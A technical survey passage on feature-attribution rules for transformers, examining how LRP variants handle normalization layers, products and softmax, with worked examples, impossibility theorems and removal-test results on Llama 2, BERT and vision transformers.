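A normalization layer divides by a computed number, which is the same as multiplying by its reciprocal, so the layer contains a product too. CP-LRP and AttnLRP have different rules for the products in attention, but in normalization layers both treat the scale as a constant, so the divisor gets no relevance.

The two common kinds of layer work on the vector at one token position. For a vector x with N components, component j of the output is

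LayerNorm: γⱼ · (xⱼ − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + βⱼ

RMSNorm: γⱼ · xⱼ / √((1/N) Σₖ xₖ² + ε)

Here γ and β are trained weights, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and is unrelated to the ε in the epsilon rule. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by γ are linear operations, which the epsilon rule already handles. The hard part is the remaining step, yⱼ = xⱼ / g(x), where g(x) is the square root.

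### Why the true gradient loses the total

If every component of x doubles, g(x) doubles too, and the output hardly changes. The sum of the Gradient×Input scores is the rate at which the output would change if all the inputs grew in proportion. That rate is close to zero, so the scores sum to nearly zero however large the output is.

Ali and colleagues calculated how much survives. For the centering and division steps of LayerNorm, Gradient×Input gives

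Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = [1 − Var(x) / (Var(x) + ε)] · Σᵢ R(yᵢ).

With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, only about one millionth of the relevance passes through the normalization layer. This is called "relevance collapse". Individual scores can still be large, because positive and negative ones can cancel, but their sum is no longer related to the output. On a graph transformer that classified handwritten digits, the sums of the Gradient×Input scores were almost anticorrelated with the model's outputs.

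AttnLRP allows a similar loss at the softmax, which Achtibat and colleagues compare to a bias, but they don't extend this comparison to normalization. Unlike a softmax, RMSNorm outputs zero when its input is zero, so it has no hidden bias to account for.

### Freezing the scale

The rule that Ali and colleagues proposed treats 1/g(x) as a constant. RMSNorm then just multiplies each component by a fixed number, and relevance passes straight through:

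R(xᵢ) = R(yᵢ).

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which mixes the components a little. Its rule is

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ [xᵢ(δᵢⱼ − 1/N) / (xⱼ − mean(x))] · R(yⱼ),

where δᵢⱼ is 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise. The scale appears above and below the fraction line and cancels. In code, the whole rule is one detach() call on the square root.

They argued for this rule on the grounds of conservation. When they froze both the attention weights and the scales, the scores summed to roughly the model's output, and they attributed the remaining gaps to biases. This is a good reason to reject the true gradient, but it doesn't favor this rule over the many other ways of dividing the relevance that would also conserve it.

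Achtibat and colleagues later derived the same rule from a Taylor expansion at x = 0. At that point, the derivative of output j with respect to every other component is zero, because those components affect output j only through the scale, which is multiplied by xⱼ = 0. The expansion therefore has a single linear term, plus a remainder. They either drop the remainder or assign it to component j, which gets all the relevance of output j in both cases.

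This derivation assumes that a vector of zeros is a sensible baseline for a real activation. At zero, the tiny constant ε alone sets the scale, so the slope is 1/√ε, or 1,000 for an ε of one millionth. If xⱼ is 3, the linear term gives an output of 3,000, while the real output is probably around 1. The remainder of about −2,999 contains all the effects of the components sharing a scale, and the derivation assigns the whole remainder to component j. The result therefore depends at least as much on that assignment as on the expansion.

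*LibraGrad* (2024), a method for vision transformers, derives the frozen rule differently, and its derivation also explains why the half rule doesn't work here. It allows any split of a product's credit between two factors as long as each factor's scores sum to its value. The reciprocal 1/g(x) fails this condition because it halves when all the inputs double, so its Gradient×Input scores sum to minus its value. Giving half the relevance to xⱼ and half to the reciprocal would therefore return one half and minus one half of the relevance to the inputs, for a total of zero. *LibraGrad* instead propagates nothing through the reciprocal.

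### What the rule leaves out

For x = (3, 4), with no learned weights and a negligible ε, RMSNorm divides each input by the root mean square, √12.5 ≈ 3.54, and outputs 0.85 and 1.13. Suppose the relevance to distribute is the first output, 0.85.

The frozen rule attributes all of the first output to the first input and none to the second. But setting the second input to zero lowers the scale to 2.12, which raises the first output by 0.57, to 1.41.

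| Method | First input | Second input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | 0.54 | −0.54 | 0 |
| Frozen scale | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Shapley value, both baselines at zero | 1.13 | −0.28 | 0.85 |
| Loss from setting that input alone to zero | 0.85 | −0.57 | 0.28 |

Gradient×Input is useless for dividing the output among the inputs, but it comes within 0.03 of the true effect of removing the second input. The Shapley value compares the input with zero, as AttnLRP's derivation does, and conserves the total, yet it gives the second input a negative score. Using zero as the reference point therefore doesn't require ignoring the scale.

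Voita and colleagues used a rule that keeps some of this negative credit. They linearized LayerNorm at the actual input and shared the remainder equally, which gives 0.97 and −0.12 in this example. Achtibat and colleagues object that equal sharing can make the scores explode, as it does with the softmax.

### When the omission matters

With more components, each one has less influence on the scale. If a vector has 4,096 components of equal size, removing one raises each of the other outputs by about 0.012%. But if one component is 100 times as large as the rest, removing it raises the others by 86%. If it is 1,000 times as large, the others grow to almost 16 times their original size.

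Small changes in scale can matter for a logit because it sums the outputs of the final normalization layer. In the vector with 4,096 equal components, removing one raises the rest of the logit by 1/8,192, while the average component contributes 1/4,096 of the logit. The omitted effect is half as large as an average contribution, but it is the same for every component, so leaving it out doesn't change their ranking. The ranking becomes unreliable when the components differ in size.

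The same arithmetic applies to larger parts of the model, such as attention heads. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied what happens when someone ablates a head, replacing its output with something else. Let S be the scale before the ablation and S′ the scale after it. If the head affects the logit only directly, with no later layers reacting, the logit changes by

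(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct effect).

Suppose the logit is 15, the head directly adds 0.5 to it, and the ablation removes that 0.5 and shrinks the scale by 2%. The first term is then about +0.3 and the second about −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The smaller scale amplifies everything else in the logit, which hides more than half of the head's contribution.

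Rushing and Nanda found that ablating a head usually shrinks the scale, probably because a head's output tends to point the same way as the rest of the residual stream. They tested one head of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zeros. Across many layers, normalization offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because the effect varied a lot between tokens and they had to cap extreme values.

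### Direct tests

The most direct test of a frozen scale is in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025), which calculated each attention head's contribution to the correct token's logit in two ways. The first kept the final LayerNorm's scale from the original run, as the frozen rule does. The second subtracted the head's output from the residual stream and recomputed the scale. On 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two results differed in GPT-2 Small by an average of 49% of the size of the true effect (95% interval: 30% to 66%).

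They also fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 that replace every scale with a fixed number, which made the models slightly less accurate. The error in those models was zero, as it must be when there is no scale to recompute, so the 49% came from freezing the scale. That figure may be near the high end, though, because subtracting a head's output is equivalent to replacing it with zeros, the kind of ablation that changed the scale most in Rushing and Nanda's experiment.

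A large error in predicting removals doesn't necessarily mean the rule is bad. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) argue that the rescaling is misleading because, when one component is removed, normalization amplifies the others and makes the missing one look unimportant. True gradients include this compensation, so they understate the component's contribution. Rushing and Nanda similarly suspect that some compensation is only a side effect of pushing the model into states it never reaches on real text, and they suggest either avoiding zero ablation or freezing LayerNorm during the ablation. If the tester also freezes the final scale, the frozen rule gets a head's direct effect right by construction.

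Edin and colleagues also tested their method, GIM, with and without the frozen normalization scale on five models and six datasets. GIM combines the frozen scale with the half rule and a softened softmax gradient. One of their measures, comprehensiveness, is the drop in the model's prediction after removing the highest-scoring tokens. Without the frozen scale, it got worse in 22 of the 30 combinations, sometimes drastically. For Llama-3.2 1B on yes/no questions, it fell from 0.69 to 0.36. Their other measure, sufficiency, tests how well the highest-scoring tokens alone support the prediction, and it got worse in 29 of the 30.

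Qwen-2.5 3B was the exception. Its comprehensiveness improved on five of the six datasets when the true gradient passed through the scale, including a rise from 0.63 to 0.81 on a hate-speech dataset. The reason is unclear from the ablation, and the smaller Qwen model mostly behaved like the other models.

Ali and colleagues had already tested their two freezing rules separately. They started with a sentence of placeholder tokens and restored the real ones in order of relevance, measuring how quickly the correct class became probable. On movie-review sentiment, Gradient×Input scored 0.847. Freezing only the attention weights raised this to 0.855, freezing only the normalization scale raised it to 0.907, and freezing both gave 0.908. The normalization rule alone beat the attention rule alone on all nine datasets. Much of CP-LRP's advantage over Gradient×Input in these tests therefore comes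 from the normalization rule, although debate about the method has mostly focused on attention.

These results are compatible with the 49% error because the studies tested different things. Baroni and colleagues checked the size of each head's effect, while the other two groups mainly checked whether the scores ranked tokens in a useful order. Scores computed with a frozen scale can rank tokens well and still be badly wrong about how much the output would change.

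Some evidence also suggests that normalization isn't always what makes gradients inaccurate. Attribution patching uses true gradients to estimate the effect of swapping an internal activation for its value on another prompt. If the scale were the main source of its errors, the method should have become more accurate in GPT-2 models without LayerNorm. Earlier work had led researchers to expect this, but Baroni and colleagues found no significant improvement.

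Two recent papers froze normalization scales during interventions, and their main results held. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches GPT-2 Small for backup heads, which become more active when other heads are missing. With every LayerNorm scale frozen, known backup heads kept 81% of that increase, and the method got better at distinguishing them from other heads. *Shared relations, specific choices* (2026) froze only the final scale, in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, and the measured effects kept their signs. Neither paper tests an attribution rule, but both suggest that rescaling is often not central to the mechanism under study.

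Researchers use the rule widely but have seldom tested it directly. LRP, AttnLRP and ALTI-Logit all freeze the scale, so comparisons among them, such as the one by Arras and colleagues, can't test that choice. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) combine the rule with several others and compare the whole set with ordinary gradients. The ablations by Ali and Edin do isolate the rule, but they compare it only with the true gradient, which loses nearly all the relevance. Nobody seems to have compared the frozen rule with a stable rule that conserves relevance and also gives the scale negative credit, as the Shapley value does in the small example.

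### Placement and very large activations

Most current models normalize a copy of the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward block (pre-norm). The original transformer and BERT normalize the stream itself after each block (post-norm). OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 instead normalize each block's output before adding it to the stream.

The placement of normalization layers affects how head contributions must be calculated. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) splits a signal in OLMo-3 into contributions from its attention heads. A calculation that skipped the extra normalization reconstructed 3.05 times the true total. Multiplying each head's output by the scale computed for that token brought the ratio to 0.9999. In pre-norm Llama-3.1, the ratio was 1.0008 with no correction. These results confirm that the contributions add up when the scale is held fixed, but they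 are not evidence of what the model would do if a head were missing. No experiments seem to compare frozen and propagated scales in otherwise similar pre-norm and post-norm models.

The frozen rule should be weakest where activations are very large. Language models often produce a few components at certain tokens that are far larger than the rest. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces these massive activations to a particular layer, where the feed-forward block generates them and the RMSNorm before that block strongly affects their size. Baroni and colleagues observed that GPT-2's residual stream has unusually high variance at the first token and at end-of-text tokens.

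Tokens with massive activations are often also attention sinks, which many heads attend to regardless of the tokens' content. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) identifies normalization as the link between the two phenomena and argues that massive activations combine with it to act like extra model parameters. This fits the arithmetic above. A huge component makes the scale so large that the others shrink to almost nothing, so the normalized vector is nearly the same on every prompt. The frozen rule credits the huge component for its own output but not for shrinking the others.

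*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) proves that the gradient passing back through RMSNorm shrinks as the scale of the input grows. Treating the scale as a constant doesn't prevent this, because the gradient is still divided by the same large number. LRP recovers the total relevance only because it then multiplies the gradient by the large input.

An attention sink alone is not a reliable warning sign. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* found that two changes to the architecture removed the massive activations but left the sinks in place. One of the changes, DynamicTanh, replaces normalization with a function that acts on each component separately, so there is no shared scale to freeze. In ordinary models, a better check is how much of a vector's squared length comes from a few components. If the share is large, a score of zero for those components' effect on the others is probably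 wrong, but no published test appears to have measured the size of the error.

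## What the mathematics guarantees and what it rules out

LRP's defenders cite conservation more than any other formal property, but it fixes only the total of the relevance scores. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, 999 of the scores can take any value as long as the last one makes up the difference. Dividing the logit equally among the tokens conserves relevance, and so does giving all of it to the first token. Achtibat and colleagues treat every conserving division as a possible solution, but add that a faithful one must also approximate the original function as closely as possible.

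Gradient-free attribution rules also count relevance absorbed by a bias or the softmax as conserved, so their totals always match. Conservation is more useful for detecting wrong scores than for confirming correct ones, because scores can sum to the output and still divide it incorrectly. If the input scores sum to almost zero, as they do when the true gradient is propagated through a normalization layer, they can't be shares of the output.

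### The order of multiplication

You et al. give an example in which the half rule contradicts itself. The function multiplies three inputs, 2, 3 and 4, to get 24. A program that multiplies two numbers at a time can start with 2 × 3 or with 3 × 4. The half rule gives 12 to the factor multiplied last and 6 to each of the other two, so the input 4 gets 12 in the first order but 6 in the second.

| Method | 2 | 3 | 4 | Sum |
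|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half rule, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Half rule, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Equal split of one three-way product | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

All three propagated answers conserve relevance. But the first gives 4 twice as much relevance as 2, and the second does the reverse, even though the function and its gradients are the same. This violates implementation invariance. Earlier work had found such violations in LRP after rearranging ReLUs or batch normalization layers. The new example involves multiplication, which attention relies on.

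Mixtral contains a three-factor product of this kind. Its router weight multiplies an expert's output, and inside the expert a gate multiplies a signal. Only a linear map lies between these two multiplications, so applying the router weight to the gate instead would give the same output. The half rule would give the router weight half of the relevance in the original version and a quarter in the rewritten one.

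Signal-take-all avoids this problem once someone has decided which factor is the signal. If the signal is the factor 4, it gets the full 24 under either grouping.

### Merging operations first

The three-way split looks like an obvious fix because it doesn't depend on how the factors are grouped, and it ranks them equally, as leave-one-out does. You et al. suggest a similar approach for transformers, merging larger blocks of attention before propagating relevance through them. They haven't tested it, and their precedent comes from image networks, where researchers merge batch normalization into the neighboring layer.

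That precedent is an easier case because two linear maps in a row are exactly one linear map, which the epsilon rule already covers. With products, someone has to decide what counts as a factor. The SwiGLU neuron from earlier has a gate input of 2, a signal of 3 and an output of 5.28. Treating the output as a product of two factors, Swish(2) and 3, assigns 2.64 to each input. But Swish(z) is itself z times a sigmoid of z, so one could merge everything into a three-way product and assign 1.76 to each factor. Two of those factors depend on the gate input, so it gets 3.52 while the signal gets 1.76. Removal scores the two inputs equally, so the extra merging makes the answer worse here.

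In standard attention, a softmax is applied between the two products, so a block that merges them is not itself a product and needs its own rule. Nobody has derived a definitive one. If merging continued until the whole model was a single operation, the Shapley value over all the tokens would be invariant. However, calculating it exactly requires running the model on every subset of the tokens, and LRP is attractive because it avoids that kind of computation.

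### Two networks with one function

To check the problem on real data, You and colleagues built two small networks that classify MNIST images of handwritten digits, shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. Both use linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, so the product of queries, keys and values is the same whether computed as (QKᵀ)V or Q(KᵀV). The two networks share their weights and compute the same function, with 85% accuracy.

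AttnLRP's pixel scores for the two networks had an average correlation of 0.79. Queries, keys and values all come from the same pixels, which probably reduces the disagreement, because relevance that moves from the values to the queries can still end up at the same pixels. AttnLRP's scores correlated with leave-one-out, which set one pixel at a time to zero, at only 0.07 in one network and −0.07 in the other.

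Integrated Gradients depends only on the function, so it necessarily passed the invariance test perfectly. For the product 2 × 3 × 4, with a baseline of zeros, it assigns 8 to each factor. But on the digits, its correlation with leave-one-out was −0.37. Invariance therefore doesn't guarantee agreement with removal, since even dividing the logit equally among the pixels is invariant.

The minus sign may come from the normalization. The researchers normalized each map to sum to one, and if they did this by dividing by the total, any map with a negative total had its signs reversed. The networks are also tiny and not very accurate by MNIST standards. The experiment proves that AttnLRP's scores can depend on how someone wrote the network, but it doesn't measure how much this matters in a language model, where the softmax prevents the same regrouping.

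### Error at the softmax

You et al. also give two theoretical reasons to distrust relevance propagated through a softmax. First, equal match scores produce equal attention weights by default, so those weights are not evidence about any input. They argue that LRP then spreads relevance evenly, while leave-one-out would give almost none to features close to zero. Second, AttnLRP's rule comes from a linear approximation around the actual scores. When the scores are large but similar, the attention looks flat, even though removing one token could change the output a great deal.

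The first argument fits older variants better than AttnLRP. In AttnLRP's rule, the relevance each score receives includes the score itself as a factor, so a score of zero receives none. If all the scores are equal, their relevance sums to zero, whatever number they share. Any evenly spread relevance must therefore come through the value path, which CP-LRP also uses, so the argument can't explain why either method would outperform the other.

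A small calculation shows that the second argument is sound. Suppose a head gives equal scores to two tokens with values 10 and 0. Each token gets half the attention, so the output is 5. Masking the first token lowers the output to 0, and masking the second raises it to 10.

| Common match score | 0 | 8 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AttnLRP, first token's score | 0 | 10 | 25 |
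| AttnLRP, second token's score | 0 | −10 | −25 |
| Loss from masking the first token | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Loss from masking the second token | −5 | −5 | −5 |

The head does the same thing in every column, but AttnLRP's attributions change from zero to five times the effect of masking. They also changed in the earlier example of adding 1 to both scores. For the saturated head earlier, the same approximation gave far too little attribution. The two errors here cancel in the sum, so checking conservation would not reveal them.

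You et al. cite CP-LRP's better agreement with leave-one-out in BERT as support, but CP-LRP removes both the softmax step and the half rule, so the comparison can't show which of them causes the error.

### The limits of one score per input

Better rules would not remove every problem because, as Ancona and colleagues proved, one score per feature can't match the effect of every deletion in a nonlinear model. In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) study how closely any list of single-feature scores can match the effects of adding or removing every subset of features. The error for a subset is the difference between the actual change in output and the sum of its features' scores.

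There are seven ways to remove one or more factors from 2 × 3 × 4, and each lowers the result by 24. The error for each removal is the gap between 24 and the sum of the removed factors' scores. With scores of 8, 8 and 8, the error is 16 for removing one factor, 8 for removing two, and 0 for removing all three. The seven errors add up to 72. The half rule's scores of 6, 6 and 12 also give 72, as do 24, 0 and 0. Every attribution that sums to 24 and has no negative scores gives the same total, so the measure can't distinguish between them. The smallest possible total is 48, which requires a score of 12 for each factor, but conservation rules this out because those scores sum to 36.

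*Sum-of-Parts* proves a lower bound of this kind for a family of polynomials with inputs of 0 or 1, in which two products share some of their features. The paper calls these features correlated, but only in the sense that they affect the output in combination; the theorem doesn't involve a probability distribution. The theorem assumes that an absent feature equals zero and that every subset matters equally. The bound is a minimum over all possible lists of scores, so for these polynomials it covers LRP and every other method that produces such a list.

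The paper also reports that the minimum error, totaled over all subsets of features, grows exponentially with the number of features. The number of subsets doubles with each new feature, so this growth doesn't imply a large error per subset. With nine features, for example, giving every feature a score of zero produces a total error of 16 when adding features, an average of about 0.03 across the 512 subsets. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to how bad the best additive scores are, or to whether they are useful.

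### Impossibility theorems and what they cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on what users can infer from the scores of methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would give it. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, a popular family of methods based on Shapley values, meet both conditions.

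In the worst case, using such scores to predict how the output responds to a small change in a feature is no better than guessing. With a single feature, completeness forces the score to equal f(x) minus f(baseline). If the function rises from 0 at the baseline to 5, then drops to 3 at the actual input and is still falling there, the score is +3, although raising the feature further would lower the output. The general proof shows that any score can accompany any local behavior, because one can always alter the model far from the input to produce the required total.

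The theorem requires a continuous range of values around the input, a baseline that extends outside that range, and a class of models flexible enough to combine any local behavior with a piecewise linear function elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are flexible enough. The researchers assume continuous inputs for convenience and expect the proof to carry over to discrete inputs with more than a few values.

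The worst case may not be typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested the scores on two practical tasks, deciding whether to raise or lower a feature and detecting whether the output is sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients did much better on some of the tables of numerical data, but no method did well on images.

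The theorem doesn't directly cover LRP, so it is narrower than Sarpong and Commey's summary of this work, which says that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. Bilodeau and colleagues define an attribution method as taking a function, a baseline and an input. LRP instead takes a particular network, and the 2 × 3 × 4 example shows that the function alone doesn't determine LRP's scores. These scores also usually don't add up to the total that completeness requires, because of biases and, in AttnLRP, the softmax.

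In a ReLU network, the epsilon rule reduces to Gradient×Input, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably detects whether a model is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. LRP's incompleteness may even help on that narrow question. But a method can fall outside an impossibility theorem and still be unreliable. The more closely an LRP variant conserves the output, the more its scores describe a total, and the single-feature example shows that a total can reveal little about nearby changes.

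The theorem also matters less for questions about removal. With one feature, a complete score equals the effect of resetting that feature to its baseline. Problems arise when someone reads the score as a prediction about small changes, or when several features interact.

As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and then running the model many times. In their example, the question is whether a model reacts to ten pixels that hold a watermark. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to catch over 90% of sensitive models without any false alarms. This takes a lot of computation, but the user knows the error rate in advance.

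*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, that is, when they carry nearly the same information. The proof relies on the Rashomon property, which here means that equally good models can rank the same two features in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model therefore can't stay the same across them. This matters to an auditor who wants to apply a finding to a retrained model. The result still allows a faithful ranking for one fixed model, which is what LRP is usually meant to explain.

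### How much the derivations prove

AttnLRP presents its derivation from deep Taylor decomposition as a strength, but the same framework can also justify signal-take-all, depending on the root point. The original paper on the framework, *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015), already treats the root point as a free choice. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) works out how much depends on that choice.

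*A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition* proves two results for ReLU networks. If the root point stays fixed when a layer's input changes slightly, the layer-by-layer procedure gives the same scores as the gradient multiplied by the difference between the input and the root. With a root at zero, this is Gradient×Input. If the root moves with the input, the scores also depend on how fast it moves, and the theory restricts that rate so little that the procedure can be used to justify any explanation.

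Sixt and Landgraf also show that a valid root must lie in the same linear region as the input, the surrounding area in which the gradient stays constant. Common rules assume a suitable root instead of searching for one. They calculated the roots these rules imply for 1,000 random inputs to a small untrained network. For the gamma rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions, only 39% of the roots had the same gradient as the input, although the theory requires all of them to. About 14% of the roots produced the same output as the input, leaving no difference in output to explain.

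These theorems don't cover a transformer with attention and Swish gates, and an untrained network can only show that violations are possible. But AttnLRP clearly has the freedom they describe. It expands products and the softmax around the actual input, but expands normalization layers around zero because that gives the desired result. For the product 2 × 3 × 4, expanding around the input leaves a remainder of −48, twice the size of the output, so the attribution of 8 to each factor depends more on how one handles the remainder than on Taylor's theorem.

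The Shapley derivation is a better defense of the half rule. It requires that factors that contribute equally to every combination get equal credit, and that the credits sum to the output. When both baselines are zero, only the half rule meets these requirements for a single multiplication. Sixt and Landgraf contrast the Shapley value, whose axioms determine a unique answer, with deep Taylor decomposition, which has no such axioms.

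But the guarantee applies to one multiplication at a time, and applying the Shapley value at each step of a chain does not give the Shapley values for the whole chain. For 2 × 3 × 4, splitting the product step by step gives 6, 6 and 12, while splitting it all at once gives 8, 8 and 8. Calculating Shapley values for the whole model would remove this inconsistency, but the resulting method would be complete and linear, so the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues would cover it.

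*Playing the network backward* proves that, on ReLU networks, both the true gradient and a family of LRP rules that weight positive and negative contributions separately arise as equilibria of two-player games. These equilibria are unique except for ties at inactive neurons. The original deep Taylor work had justified only the rule in this family that uses only positive contributions. The game result answers the complaint that such rules have no coherent theory, but it can't show that the rules are faithful, because the researchers designed the games to recover known rules. It also doesn't support AttnLRP's treatment of attention, because the games hold the attention weights fixed.

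### Scores for groups and pairs

If scores for single factors can't represent a product, one can score the group of factors instead. In the example, a score of 24 for the group {2, 3, 4}, counted only when all three factors are present, matches the effect of every possible removal. *Sum-of-Parts* proves that for any polynomial written as a sum of m products, m suitable groups are enough to bring the error to zero.

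Finding the groups is difficult because a prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. The method in *Sum-of-Parts* trains an attention module to propose up to 20 groups, each with the top 20% of the features, then runs the original model on each group separately and adds up the results with learned weights. The explanation is exact for this new combined predictor, but it does not explain the original model's single run on the full input, which an auditor would usually want to understand.

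Group scores also depend on the choice of baseline. For the product 3 × 4, if both factors have a baseline of 0, the pair gets all 12. If the first factor is instead a gate with a baseline of 1, the second factor alone gets 4 and the pair gets 8. Reporting the 8 separately is still more honest than splitting it equally between the factors without saying so, because the reader can see how much of the output depended on both.

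### Bounds on LRP values

There are also positive results about LRP, mostly about how stable its numbers are. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, study two rules for linear layers. One is the gamma rule. The other, LRP-β, normalizes positive and negative contributions separately, multiplying the positive shares by 1 + β and the negative ones by β. For one unit of relevance at the output of a network with n layers, the scores under LRP-β fall within a range of width

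1 if β = 0, and 2ⁿ⁻¹(1 + 2β)(1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹ if β > 0.

The bound for LRP-β doesn't depend on the size of the network's weights, whereas the corresponding bound for gradients grows with the weights in every layer. So large weights alone can't make LRP-β scores explode. The bound is tight only for β = 0, where all contributions are positive. With β = 1 and ten layers, it is already 786,432.

People often average attributions over many noisy copies of an input, and a smaller range guarantees that fewer copies are needed for a given accuracy. Binder and colleagues tested this on 1,000 images with three vision models, comparing pairs of averages over 25 to 100 copies. In the Swin transformer with 25 copies, the gap between two averages was about 14,000 times as large for the gradient as for LRP with β = 0. Much of this was a difference in units. After they rescaled the averages to equal length, the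 ratio fell to 3.3, and LRP's advantage disappeared for ResNet-50 with β = 1 and 25 copies.

The proofs cover linear layers with ordinary activation functions, but not products of attention weights and values. Their bound is independent of the model's weights, but it doesn't extend to the epsilon rule, which AttnLRP uses for linear layers in language models. A stable average is also not necessarily faithful. Binder and colleagues suggest that the same independence from the weights explains why randomizing a model's parameters changes LRP maps only slightly, which is not clearly an advantage for an auditor who wants to know what the model learned.

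## Tests that remove tokens from the input

No theorem settles which rule to use on a real language model, so researchers usually compare rules by experiment. They remove tokens from the input, run the model again, and check whether removing the highly scored tokens changes the output most. Achtibat and colleagues used such a test to argue for sending relevance through the attention weights, while You and colleagues used a similar one to argue against it.

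### How a removal curve works

The tester ranks the tokens by their attribution scores, then replaces them one by one with a neutral value, from the highest score down, until none are left. The model's logits, recorded after each replacement, form the "most relevant first" curve, which should drop quickly if the ranking is faithful. The tester then goes back to the full text and repeats the process from the lowest score up. The resulting "least relevant first" curve should stay high for as long as possible.

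With N tokens, and xₖ for the input after k removals, the average height of a curve is

A = (1/N) Σₖ f(xₖ), for k from 0 to N − 1,

and the usual score, here called the removal area, is

Δ = A(least relevant first) − A(most relevant first).

Suppose three tokens add 10, 2 and 1 to a logit of 13 and don't interact. Removing the largest contributors first gives logits of 13, 3 and 1, which average 5.67. Removing the smallest first gives 13, 12 and 10, which average 11.67. The removal area is the difference between these averages, 6. A random ranking scores zero on average. The area is in units of the logit, so we can use it to compare two methods on the same model and dataset, but not across models.

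Correlation with leave-one-out (LOO) also uses deletions, but it deletes each token separately from the full text and compares the sizes of the scores as well as their order. In the example, scores of 10, 1 and 2 correlate at 0.98 with the true effects, although they put the last two tokens in the wrong order. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 have the right order but correlate at only 0.91. The removal area is larger for the second set, at 6 against 5.33. The two measures can therefore disagree even when the model has no interactions.

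### AttnLRP on Llama 2 and vision transformers

The claim that propagating relevance through attention works better comes mainly from removal tests that Achtibat and colleagues ran on Llama 2 7B. For IMDB movie reviews, they froze the model and trained an added classification layer, which reached 93% accuracy. For Wikipedia, the model predicted the next word from the first 512 tokens of an article. They used 4,000 random samples and removed a token by setting its embedding vector to zero.

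| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| SmoothGrad (gradients averaged over noisy inputs) | 0.25 | −2.22 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The standard errors were about 0.05 on IMDB and 0.13 on Wikipedia, so AttnLRP's lead is too large to be noise. Gradient×Input did barely better than a random ranking. CP-LRP did much better than the plain gradient methods, but on Wikipedia it scored worse than a version of attention rollout.

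Only about half of AttnLRP's improvement over CP-LRP comes from its attention rule. When Achtibat and colleagues started from CP-LRP and replaced one rule at a time, the new attention rule raised the IMDB score from 1.72 to 2.09. The rest of the improvement came from the half rule for the gated feed-forward layers. On Wikipedia, the attention rule raised the score from 7.85 to 9.49, and the half rule then raised it to 10.93. Achtibat and colleagues also devised the frozen gate rule that the half rule replaced, as an extension of CP-LRP.

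On vision transformers, the attention rule mattered much less. For ViT-B-16, tested on 3,200 ImageNet photographs, AttnLRP scored 6.19 and the original CP-LRP scored 2.53. But AttnLRP also used the gamma rule, which favors positive contributions, in many of its linear layers. CP-LRP with the same change scored 6.06. The gap was also small on two larger vision transformers, where AttnLRP scored 7.17 and 6.06 and the modified CP-LRP scored 6.97 and 5.99. Achtibat and colleagues chose the gamma settings by searching for the best removal scores, which probably inflated both methods' scores somewhat. The comparison is still fair because both methods ended up with the same settings.

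The separate curves from this experiment show why the test needs both removal orders. For ViT-B-16, AttnLRP's curves averaged 7.67 with the least relevant parts removed first and 1.48 with the most relevant removed first. AtMan, a method that suppresses parts of the input inside the attention weights, averaged 6.27 and 5.57. It was fairly good at finding parts of the image the model didn't need, but removing the parts it ranked highest barely weakened the prediction.

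### The BERT results

You et al. compared the two rules on versions of BERT-base, an older and smaller transformer, fine-tuned to classify sentiment. They used SST, a dataset of single sentences from movie reviews, and IMDB again. They removed a token by masking it so that no other token could attend to it.

| Method | SST, correlation with LOO | SST, removal area | IMDB, correlation with LOO | IMDB, removal area |
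|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| LOO itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

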